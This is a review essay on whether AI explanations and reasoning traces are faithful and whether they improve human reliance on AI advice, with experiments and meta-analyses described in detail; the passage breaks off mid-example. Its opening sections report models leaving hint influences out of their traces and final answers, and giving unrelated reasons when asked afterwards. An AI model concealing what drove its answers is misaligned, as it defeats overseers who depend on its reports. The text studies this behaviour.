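A language model generates text one fragment at a time, each based on all the text before it. To turn the model into an agent, developers give it a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, and run it in a loop. The model writes a plan or a next step. If that text includes a command to use a tool, a program runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

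Reasoning models also write out their working before they answer. This working, often called a chain of thought, is one kind of reasoning trace, the visible text or list of steps an agent gives to account for its work. It looks like the explanation a supervisor would want, and many researchers treat it as one. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems and 16 of 42 on medical AI presented chains of thought as a way to make models interpretable.

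It is fairly easy to check whether an agent followed its plan by looking at the record of its tool commands, but its stated reasons are harder to check. Developers typically train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, which encourages text that helps the model reach those answers, even if it omits some of what influenced them. The model can also use anything in its instructions without writing it down.

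A model's reasoning trace nevertheless influences its answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence into the trace, as though the model had written it, giving a reason to leave out an obvious choice such as Einstein. The obvious choice appeared in over 99% of lists without the insertion, but in 7% to 44% of lists with it, depending on the model and the reason.

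*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares a model's reasoning trace to a scratchpad that helps the model remember and plan. METR argues that a supervisor can learn a lot from a scratchpad even if it isn't a complete account. Research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) supports this to some extent, since traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to do the task. On easier tasks, a model may settle on its answer early and keep writing long afterwards.

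Influences that never appear in a model's reasoning trace can still affect it. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that a model makes many small choices as it writes, such as which consideration to raise next, and that hidden information can bias each of them. Every step may look plausible even though the reasoning as a whole is biased towards one answer, so a reader who checks only for logical errors may find none.

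### Testing whether a trace is faithful

The usual test of faithfulness is to plant an influence and check whether it appears in the trace. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this test to 12 openly available reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered each question first normally and then with a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured it. If the model switched to that option, Young counted it as influenced, and another AI model judged whether the trace acknowledged relying on the hint.

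Models acknowledged the hint in their traces for 69.7% of the 10,276 influenced answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear relation to model size. It also depended on the hint, at 79.4% when the hint offered a stolen answer key but only 35.5% when the model was told that it had chosen the option in an earlier conversation.

These percentages depend heavily on the details of the test. Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was higher, at 74.8%, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge more lenient. When Young used a different method to classify the same answers, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. The test shows that omissions are common, but no single percentage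 reliably measures how faithful a model is.

Some traces that seem to omit the hint may be faithful, because a model can change its answer by chance when the wording of a prompt changes. Young ran each question only once with each hint, so the design can't identify these cases. They matter most for hints that seldom change the answer, such as the one about an earlier conversation, which changed only 650 of about 6,000 answers.

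Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the test confuses an incomplete account with an unfaithful one, because any short text has to leave out most of what happened inside the model. They found that giving models more room to write raised the share of hints mentioned to as much as 90% in some settings. This weakens the case that models can't report such influences, but it doesn't help a supervisor who has only the shorter trace if that trace omits the reason the answer is wrong.

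Hint tests may also become less useful as models improve. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* defends the method in its title, but quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 used hints much less than earlier models did, which made the company's tests less informative. Researchers can instead intervene in the trace by cutting it short or inserting a mistake. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes testing whether a model needs its trace from testing whether an error in the trace carries through to the answer, but a trace can pass both tests and still leave out a hint the model used.

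The final answer users see is often less complete than the trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers influenced by hints. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in the trace but not in the final answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. Asking the model afterwards doesn't reliably reveal what influenced it. When Hao and colleagues asked why the obvious choice was missing, the three models gave the inserted reason 14%, 35% and 71% of the time if it was plausible, but only 1%, 5% and 18% of the time if it was outrageous, such as hatred of humans. Otherwise they offered unrelated reasons, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields. These rates may be somewhat too low, because the follow-up questions seem to have included cases where the model had kept the obvious choice on its list.

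Tools that read a model's internal activity can detect the influence of planted hints, but in one test they did not help predict behaviour that arose without them. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites work by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, predicted the use of a planted hint before the model had written any of its trace. The probes did as well as an AI monitor that read the whole trace. However, researchers who plant a hint know what to look for. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three tools that read internal activity help when no hint has been planted. An AI model had to predict whether particular changes to a prompt would alter another model's behaviour, and none of the tools made its predictions better than reading the conversation alone.

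### Faithful explanations of wrong answers

Karvonen and colleagues test an explanation by whether it helps predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, misread a short piece of code. randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model answered 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", which suggest the limits of a range, but the code used them differently. When an automated investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

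"The model relied on the parameter names" is therefore a well-supported explanation of a wrong answer. An explanation that the model had worked through the arithmetic would have been unfaithful even if the answer had been right, because faithfulness depends on whether an explanation matches how the agent produced its answer.

Whether an explanation is faithful matters to the doctor using the insulin system. Suppose a nurse has typed the patient's weight as 190 kilograms instead of 90, and the system recommends too high a dose. A faithful explanation would cite the weight, and the doctor could look at the patient and see the mistake. An unfaithful one might cite the patient's high blood sugar, which is real, and make the dose look reasonable. But even the faithful explanation helps only if the doctor notices that 190 is wrong, and someone who has never met the patient would see a high weight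 as a good reason for a high dose.

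## Why would an explanation improve or worsen reliance?

In the case of the mistyped weight, the explanation helped by giving the doctor something to check. An explanation could also help by making a check quick enough to bother with, or by teaching the doctor, over many cases, where the system tends to fail. But it could make the doctor more likely to give the wrong dose if it is persuasive because it looks competent, or if it takes up attention the doctor needs for the patient.

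| What the explanation does | Effect on right advice | Effect on wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a check possible | People accept more of it | People reject more of it |
| Makes a check cheaper | People accept more of it | People reject more of it, if the check is now worth its cost |
| Teaches where the agent fails | People accept more of it outside the weak spots | People reject more of it in the weak spots |
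| Persuades by looking competent | People accept more of it | People accept more of it too |
| Overloads attention | People judge it less well | People judge it less well |

In terms of signal detection, the first three raise sensitivity, persuasion lowers the threshold for accepting advice, and overload lowers sensitivity.

### Something to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Suppose an agent reports that a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, a person must either solve the maze or take the agent's word for it. If the agent draws the path, the person can check that it crosses no walls, which is much quicker than searching for a path.

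Most explanations don't let a person check the agent's answer. Fok and Weld invent a film review that opens by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. An AI system classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The praise may be what swayed the system, but it doesn't show whether the review is positive overall. Highlighting would show where Einstein was born if it picked out the sentence naming Ulm in a source the reader trusted. Faithfulness therefore matters less than it might seem for a single decision. An explanation that misreports how the agent got its answer can still help if the person can use it to check the answer.

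Some checks can show that an answer is wrong without showing what the right answer is. If a suggested path crosses a wall, the person knows it is wrong but has to solve the maze from scratch to find out whether another path works. Other answers can't be checked when they are given, such as a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. The insulin recommendation can be partly checked, since the doctor can verify the patient's weight and blood sugar but not whether eight units is the right dose for those values.

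Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer and whether people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. People with the AI outperformed both in all five results with verifiable explanations, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, they also did so with only a recommendation and a confidence score. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable when the outcomes were already known. The five successes also all come from mazes or question answering, so the type of task may explain some of the difference.

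### Is the check worth making?

A check can be possible and still not be worth the time. Suppose an agent is wrong in 10% of cases, each error costs 60 minutes, and checking catches 80% of errors. On average, a check saves

0.10 × 0.80 × 60 = 4.8 minutes.

Someone trying to save time should skip a check that takes six minutes but make one that takes two. An explanation that shortens the check by that much would therefore lead this person to catch four in five errors instead of accepting them all. If the agent is wrong in only 2% of cases, however, checking saves an average of 0.96 minutes, which is less than the two minutes it takes, so the person should skip even the shorter check.

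Over 100 cases, the first agent makes ten errors, and a person who checks every case misses two. The better agent makes two errors, and a person who checks nothing misses both. With the better agent, the person saves 200 minutes of checking, but a patient affected by the errors is no better off.

People's beliefs about the agent also affect whether they check its work. If a fluent explanation convinces someone that the first agent is wrong in 4% of cases, the two-minute check will seem worth only 1.92 minutes. The explanation will then discourage the person from checking, even though it has made checking quick.

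*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people weigh benefits and drawbacks in this way. In five experiments with 731 participants in total, participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people in pilot studies. In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants also saw the suggested route highlighted. Whenever the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

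Highlighting the route reduced overreliance in mazes 50 squares across, but made no clear difference in mazes 10 or 25 squares across. A small maze takes about as long to solve as to check, while a large one is slow to solve but its highlighted route is easy to follow. The researchers had correctly predicted the reduction in the largest mazes, but had also expected one in the mazes 25 squares across.

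Their second experiment helps to separate whether people can check a suggestion from how much effort checking takes. Some participants got the route as a written list of moves, such as left, up and right. The list contained everything they needed, but following it through a maze took effort. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted route, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. In another experiment, raising the bonus for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance, as expected if people weigh the effort of checking against the reward.

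The researchers also tried making errors obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw it, and each received about three wrong suggestions.

### Explanations that persuade

The earlier experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) were much less encouraging. The researchers recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer the law-school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. Bansal's team chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, at 84% for the reviews and 65% for the questions. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

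One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted passages for the reviews and short written arguments for the questions. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% with the recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its choice. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

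These averages combine two opposite changes. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explaining the AI's choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as we would expect if explanations persuade people. Few people seem to have used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. The researchers analysed participants' own descriptions, and only about 5% of those from people who saw explanations mentioned doing this.

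Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations saved no effort because the reviews were too easy and the law-school arguments too hard to follow. That could explain why the explanations didn't help. But if people had ignored explanations that weren't worth checking, they would have accepted as much wrong advice as they did without explanations. Effort can explain why explanations did harm only if they also change something else, such as how often people think the AI is wrong.

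The maze experiments don't show that persuasion is weak, because every wrong route visibly crossed a wall. Bansal's team, by contrast, wrote a supporting argument for every law-school answer, including the wrong ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to keep trust out of their experiments by calling the AI's answers "suggestions", not revealing its accuracy, and giving no feedback during the main task.

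Researchers also have not settled whether explanations help most with hard tasks. *Explanations Reduce Overreliance on AI for Easy Decisions* (2024) reports that explanations helped with easy decisions but not with hard ones. The two results may be compatible, because a bigger maze is much harder to solve but only a little harder to check, whereas in many other tasks, whatever makes the decision hard also makes the explanation hard to judge.

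### Learning the agent's weak spots, or having too much to read

The book review task in Bansal's study was an exception to the persuasion pattern. When the AI was wrong, explaining its choice improved participants' accuracy by 5%. Most of the AI's errors were on reviews that people found easy, and participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. The researchers suggest that people noticed the clear mistakes and came to rely on the AI less. But the group without explanations got the same feedback on the same errors, so the highlights in the explanations must have helped, perhaps by showing that the AI had picked out the wrong words. The result fits equally well with participants learning to rely on the AI less and with their using the highlights to check each answer directly.

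In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested teaching more directly by telling people which kinds of cases an AI system got wrong. This improved overall accuracy, but people corrected the described failures inconsistently. The more consistent effect was that they accepted the AI's advice more often in other cases. That is sensible if most of the AI's errors are of the kinds described, so greater acceptance after an explanation doesn't always mean that people were persuaded without good reason.

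The evidence for overload is thinner. *Engaging with AI* (2025) scored several interface designs by how much information their explanations contained and argues that a moderate load works best. However, designs that scored 1.20, 1.52 and 1.97 didn't significantly improve performance, and the paper describes a visual explanation that scored 1.75 as a moderate load that encourages engagement. These scores are close and the designs also differ in kind, so the results can't show that the amount of information is what matters. In the mazes, the laborious written routes didn't help, but they didn't make overreliance worse than having no explanation.

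### Written reasons and evidence

Newer experiments report responses to right and wrong advice separately, which makes it easier to compare persuasion with checking. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Participants saw GPT-4's verdict, which was right in 80% of the cases shown. Depending on the condition, they also saw its written reasoning, highlighted parts of the tutor's words, or both. Written reasoning significantly increased overreliance and reduced underreliance, while highlighting had no significant effect on either.

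In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to fact-check. An AI system labelled each claim true or false and gave a level of certainty. One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict, and another saw a written explanation of the system's uncertainty. Everyone could open two evidence documents in the same window before choosing whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

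The table gives the acceptance rates and the d′ and c calculated from them. The rates for the praise task are averages over the tutors and lay people.

| Task and display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise: verdict only | 83.0% | 70.8% | 0.41 | −0.75 |
| Praise: with written reasoning | 86.5% | 77.4% | 0.35 | −0.93 |
| Fact-checking: no explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | −0.12 |
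| Fact-checking: verdict explained | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | −0.22 |
| Fact-checking: uncertainty explained | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | −0.05 |

In the praise task, written reasoning made people more willing to agree with the AI but no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. They spent about four or five seconds longer on each case, so they had not simply skipped the reasoning. This is good evidence that it persuaded them. But some of the overreliance had nothing to do with the AI, because people working alone gave the same wrong answers in just over half of these cases.

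The tutors accepted less advice than the lay people, whether it was right or wrong. Their expertise seems to have made them more sceptical but no better at telling right advice from wrong. Averaged over all the conditions, they were 71% accurate, compared with 75% for the lay people, because the AI was right more often than the tutors were.

People told right from wrong advice much better in the fact-checking task, and the written explanations made no significant difference to their reliance. The evidence documents may explain the improvement, but every group had them, so the experiment can't test this. It more clearly supports the idea that people check advice more when checking takes less effort. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas Warren and colleagues report that only 10% to 28% of people in earlier studies followed links to outside sources. Putting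 the evidence one click away in the same window probably made reading it worth the effort.

Written explanations also reduced how much evidence people read. Without one, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% with one. The explanations may have summarised the documents well enough that people didn't need to open them all, or they may have persuaded people to stop looking. Acceptance rates hardly changed, which is consistent with both possibilities.

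Persuasion better explains the results of *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025). The study gave 752 people a task in which the person knew something relevant that the AI didn't. Showing the AI's reasoning increased trust and agreement, and people made less use of what they alone knew. Brief and extensive reasoning both had this effect, so overload is an unlikely cause. Checking the AI's logic would not have been enough, since sound reasoning can still leave out a fact that only the person has.

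### Trust, responsibility and the person reading

An explanation could persuade people to rely on an agent by making it seem more competent, or by making them feel less responsible for the result. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) examined both possibilities with 200 people who judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. About half saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers had altered some of the AI's inputs to produce errors, so it was right only half the time.

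Participants who found the AI more transparent also tended to trust its competence more and hold it more responsible for the outcome. Both attitudes were associated with switching more often from a right answer to a wrong one. After the researchers controlled for these attitudes, greater perceived transparency was associated with fewer such switches. Explanations might therefore help people spot errors but also make them less inclined to look for them.

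How responsible a person feels for an error also affects whether they check for one. If an error wastes 60 minutes but the person feels responsible for only 20 of them, a check is worth 1.6 minutes to them, so they will skip one that takes two minutes.

However, the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations. They measured trust and responsibility in a questionnaire after the task, so people who had often followed the AI may have justified this by rating it highly. The correlation between seeing explanations and switching to wrong answers was just 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200. The experiment makes the two routes plausible but doesn't establish that explanations caused people to switch to wrong answers more often.

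If the effort of thinking matters, explanations should be most useful to people who enjoy thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed data from 242 people deciding on loan and job applications. Some had seen which features mattered in the individual case, and others had seen a more general account of the model's behaviour. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of the individual case reduced overreliance among people with a low need for cognition and increased it among those with a high need.

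The cost account predicts the reverse. Persuasion can explain why keen thinkers did worse, if they engaged more with the AI's reasons, but not why the others did better. The result comes from only 133 decisions and was barely significant (p = 0.041). The percentages in the paper's text also don't match its regression table, so only the direction of the effect is usable. In the largest mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues found no clear sign that need for cognition changed the effect of explanations.

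### When the explanation itself is wrong

Experiments with deliberately incorrect explanations suggest that an explanation's content matters, and that people don't take just any explanation as a sign of competence. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes one in which people identified birds with an AI system's help. Incorrect explanations made them less accurate. Non-experts' accuracy fell most, perhaps because they were less able to see that an explanation didn't match the bird. The paper points out that such results could reflect changes in trust or reliance rather than a misunderstanding of the AI.

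The results of another experiment it describes, on architectural styles, are harder to explain by trust alone. Incorrect written explanations made people less accurate both while they had the AI's help and when they later classified buildings without it. They seem to have learned bad rules from the explanations, which can happen even when the advice is right. Measuring only whether people accepted the advice would not have revealed that harm.

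Content can also make a false explanation more convincing than a true one. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. Readers who engage closely with an explanation are therefore safer only if they can check it against the evidence.

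## Do explanations improve joint decisions on average?

Individual experiments have produced conflicting results, so a reader could argue for or against explanations by citing only some of them. A meta-analysis guards against this by combining every experiment that meets stated criteria and giving more weight to those with more precise estimates.

Experiments score decisions in different ways, so meta-analysts convert each result into a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 means a gain of 5 percentage points.

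*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 studies, from 27 articles, in which people sorted cases into categories. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) addresses the same questions with nine articles. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments on people working with AI, with or without explanations.

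| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haag | AI help with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Haag | AI help with explanations, against AI help without them | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Schemmer and colleagues | AI help with explanations, against no help | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Schemmer and colleagues | AI help with explanations, against AI help without them | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
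| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with AI, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

### What explanations add to advice

People with explained advice do much better than people with no help, but most of that gain comes from the advice itself. In Haag's analysis, explanations add about 0.9 points of accuracy when the standard deviation is 10 points. In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, Short (2026) credits Schemmer and colleagues with finding that explanations improve performance, but this is true only in comparison with people who had no AI.

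Haag's estimate is close to the earlier one and much more precise, because it draws on 7,706 participants, while Schemmer and colleagues had 999 observations. The two analyses share some articles, so their estimates are not independent. Schemmer and colleagues counted confidence scores as explanations, while Haag allowed them in the group without explanations. If confidence scores help people, Haag's choice would make explanations look less useful.

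Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or participants dropped after the experiment began. The effect of adding explanations was 0.05 in low-risk studies (−0.04 to 0.14) and 0.28 in high-risk studies (0.11 to 0.45). Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero (−0.01 to 0.15). Only four studies were high-risk, so their larger gains might come from something else they share, such as easier tasks.

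The type of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attribution had an effect of 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19), similar past cases 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) and counterfactuals −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21). Only the first effect is distinguishable from zero, but the intervals overlap so much that the three types can't be ranked from these data.

Haag concludes that the benefit of explanations depends heavily on the setting, but the evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. About half of the variation among the 68 results was beyond what chance would produce. After Haag removed five outliers, that share fell to 15%, and the average effect was still 0.10. This suggests that large effects on accuracy, good or bad, are uncommon. It doesn't prove that explanations have the same small effect everywhere, because removing outliers always makes the remaining results look more alike.

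As in a single experiment, a small effect on accuracy can hide a large effect on reliance. Suppose an agent is right 75% of the time on a two-option task, and its explanations lead people to accept 4 more of every 100 right recommendations and 12 more of every 100 wrong ones. Accuracy changes by

0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 12 = 0 points.

Haag analysed only accuracy, so the result can't show whether people ignore explanations or whether explanations improve accuracy when the advice is right and reduce it when the advice is wrong, as they did in two of Bansal's three tasks. If those gains and losses cancelled out, a meta-analysis of accuracy would find no effect, even though people had become noticeably worse at catching errors.

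### Teams that do worse than one of their members

Vaccaro and colleagues use a harder standard, under which a person and a system together must do better than either would alone. Suppose a dosing system alone is right 90% of the time, a doctor alone 80%, and the doctor with the system 86%. The system helps the doctor, but more patients would get the right dose if the doctor always followed its recommendation.

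The average experiment had this pattern, but the result depended strongly on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat them by 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66), and where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54 (0.37 to 0.71). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with Cabrera's experiments, which used an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. People were 81% accurate at classifying birds alone and 90% accurate with the AI's help. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with help, which was still less accurate than the AI alone.

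Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. Part of the reason may simply be how often the person is right when the two disagree. On the hotel reviews, this would be only about 31% of the time if the person's errors were unrelated to the AI's. Someone in that position loses accuracy by overruling the AI at random, and needs considerable skill to choose which recommendations to overrule.

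Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference to how the human and AI together compared with the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers give explanations less attention. Their evidence is less direct than Haag's, because it largely compares different experiments, whereas Haag compared groups within the same experiment. The overall loss of 0.23 is not evidence against explanations, because an explanation could raise the doctor's accuracy from 86% to 88% and still leave the doctor less accurate than the system.

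### Explanations with and without feedback

People who never learn whether a recommendation was right have little chance to discover where an agent fails. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, checked the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's analysis and found that only ten included experiments that gave participants the correct answers as they worked. The typical experiment had one session, no practice and 30 decisions, so each participant would have seen about three errors from an agent that is wrong 10% of the time.

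When people had both explanations and feedback, they and the AI together outperformed the better of the two working alone by 0.30, though the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. When people had explanations without feedback, the pair fell short of that benchmark by 0.31 (0.11 to 0.48). The estimated difference between the two situations is 0.60 (0 to 0.94). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

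This fits the idea that explanations help people learn an agent's weaknesses. A highlighted word may mean little at first, but someone who repeatedly sees the AI make mistakes when it highlights sarcastic praise can learn to distrust it in those cases. In three datasets that recorded each decision in order, Berger and colleagues also found that people came to side with a better-performing AI over time only when they had informative signals to learn from.

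The comparison can't show that feedback caused the gains, because none of the experiments randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. Experiments with feedback may also have differed from the others in their tasks, their participants or the gap in ability between people and AI. According to the supplement to Berger and colleagues, only four of the ten papers with feedback also tested explanations, so the comparison draws on few sources.

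One of the four, the paper by Bansal and colleagues, shows how the comparison can mislead. In their beer-review task, everyone received feedback, and people with explained advice beat both the AI and people working alone. The reanalysis therefore counts the task as a success for explanations combined with feedback. But people who saw the advice without explanations did just as well, so the explanations can't be the reason for the success. Bansal's team had also matched the AI's accuracy to people's, which removed most of the AI advantage that Vaccaro and colleagues had linked to losses.

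Berger and colleagues tried to rule out such alternatives by adding the factors that Vaccaro's team had examined to the analysis, one at a time. The effects kept the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring, but four papers are too few to separate differences that occur together. The loss without feedback means that people working with the AI did worse than the better of the two alone. It does not mean that they would have done better without the explanations.

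An experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning people to four groups that receive explanations, feedback, both or neither, and testing whether explanations help more when people also get feedback. Even a clear result might not carry over to a hospital. Berger and colleagues note that late or noisy feedback makes learning harder, and a doctor who gives insulin sees the patient's blood sugar only later, after meals and other drugs have also affected it.

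### Why reviews of agent transparency are more favourable

Researchers who study operators in military, aviation and nuclear work have reached more hopeful conclusions. In the five studies Bhaskara reviewed, showing operators an agent's reasoning generally improved their performance, although in some, further information made it worse. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments and found the clearest benefits when operators had to accept or reject an agent's proposals. In three of these experiments, people with more transparent displays accepted more correct proposals and rejected more incorrect ones. Decision accuracy did not fall in any of these experiments. When people only watched the agent, the benefits were unclear.

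Van de Merwe and colleagues counted results instead of pooling them, because many of the papers left out the necessary statistics. Counting doesn't measure the size of the effect, and it treats an experiment with 10 participants much like one with 176. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) did pool results in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*. According to Short, who gives no intervals, they found that transparency reduced errors by 0.99 standard deviations, and raised trust by 0.81 and dependence by 0.45. That reduction in errors is 11 times the gain in accuracy that Haag attributes to explanations.

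Differences in what people saw probably account for some of this gap. A feature attribution usually points to inputs that are already on the screen, such as words in a review. Transparent displays often add facts about the task, such as a vehicle's fuel use or the time it needs to reach a search area. An operator could use those facts to choose a vehicle without help from the agent. An experiment that compares a bare recommendation with a recommendation plus fuel figures therefore can't separate the effect of understanding the agent from the effect of knowing about the fuel.

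Such facts can also expose an error. In several of the proposal experiments, operators could check each plan against a list of criteria or constraints, much as people could check whether a highlighted route went through a wall. Whether this works depends on the kind of error. In Short's experiments, participants were asked to close a school if they expected more than six inches of snow. If software miscalculates a forecast of four inches from measurements that indicate eight, showing the measurements reveals the mistake. If the measurements also indicate four inches and eight fall anyway, showing them could not have helped.

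Sargent's results suggest that exposing errors is not the main source of the benefit. Transparency reduced people's errors by 1.02 standard deviations in routine work, but by only 0.44 when the automation failed and they had to recover. Dependence rose by 0.22 in routine work and by 0.92 during failures. If the larger rise means people went along with failing automation, they were over-relying on it, although they made fewer errors overall.

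The choice of outcome explains less of the difference between the analyses. Van de Merwe and colleagues included measures of workload and of how well operators understood the situation, and an operator can improve on either without making better decisions. But Sargent measured the reduction in errors, which is close to the outcome Haag measured, so something else must explain the difference between those two analyses. One possible explanation is that effects are measured in standard deviations. An improvement of 5 percentage points is an effect of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 10 points, but 1.0 if participants are more alike and the standard deviation is 5.

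Results also depend on which displays are compared. All 17 experiments in van de Merwe's review compared less transparent displays with more transparent ones, but the displays differed in how many kinds of information they added and where it appeared. In one nuclear control-room study, operators did better when information about the automation appeared beside the equipment it controlled, but detected fewer problems when the information appeared on separate screens.

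To make the comparisons more alike, Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, separated 46 eligible experiments into those that added one type of information and those that added two or more. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* pooled ten comparable studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Ten studies could easily miss a modest benefit, but they should be less likely to miss an effect as large as Sargent's. The more favourable average may therefore depend on displays that change several things at once.

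## Does transparency help operators who supervise uncrewed vehicles and ships?

In one line of experiments on uncrewed vehicles, participants choose which vehicle to send on a mission. The figures they need are on the screen whether or not the agent shows its reasoning, which largely avoids the problem of transparency displays that also add facts about the task.

This research goes back to an experiment by Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. Participants directed a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles, and an agent recommended a first and a second plan for each mission. The agent was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. When it revealed more, participants performed better and trusted it more, without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload.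 Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, studied a similar agent in a base-defence task. Later researchers cite both experiments as evidence that transparency helps people use advice accurately without slowing them down. However, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues had earlier warned, in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (2017), that showing the agent's uncertainty might lower trust and make the system seem less usable.

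### What a missed hazard looks like

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) used a later version of the task. In each mission, participants compare two vehicles, which may travel by air, land or water, on three criteria: time to the search area, how easily others could discover them, and fuel use. A lower figure is better on all three. Weights on the screen show how much each criterion matters in that mission, for example 80%, 10% and 10%. The map also shows four environmental factors, such as rain. A factor counts only if it lies on a vehicle's path, and its symbol shows which criterion it changes and by how much.

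The agent, called the Recommender, proposes one vehicle as Plan A. The participant has 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other vehicle, Plan B. When the agent is wrong, it has overlooked a hazard on a vehicle's path, miscalculated a hazard's effect, or both. In this invented mission, time carries 80% of the weight and the agent has overlooked a storm:

| | Vehicle 1 (recommended) | Vehicle 2 |
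|---|---|---|
| Time before hazards | 30 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Storm on the path | adds 14 minutes | none |
| Correct time | 44 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Time on the agent's chart | 30 minutes, no storm symbol | 35 minutes |

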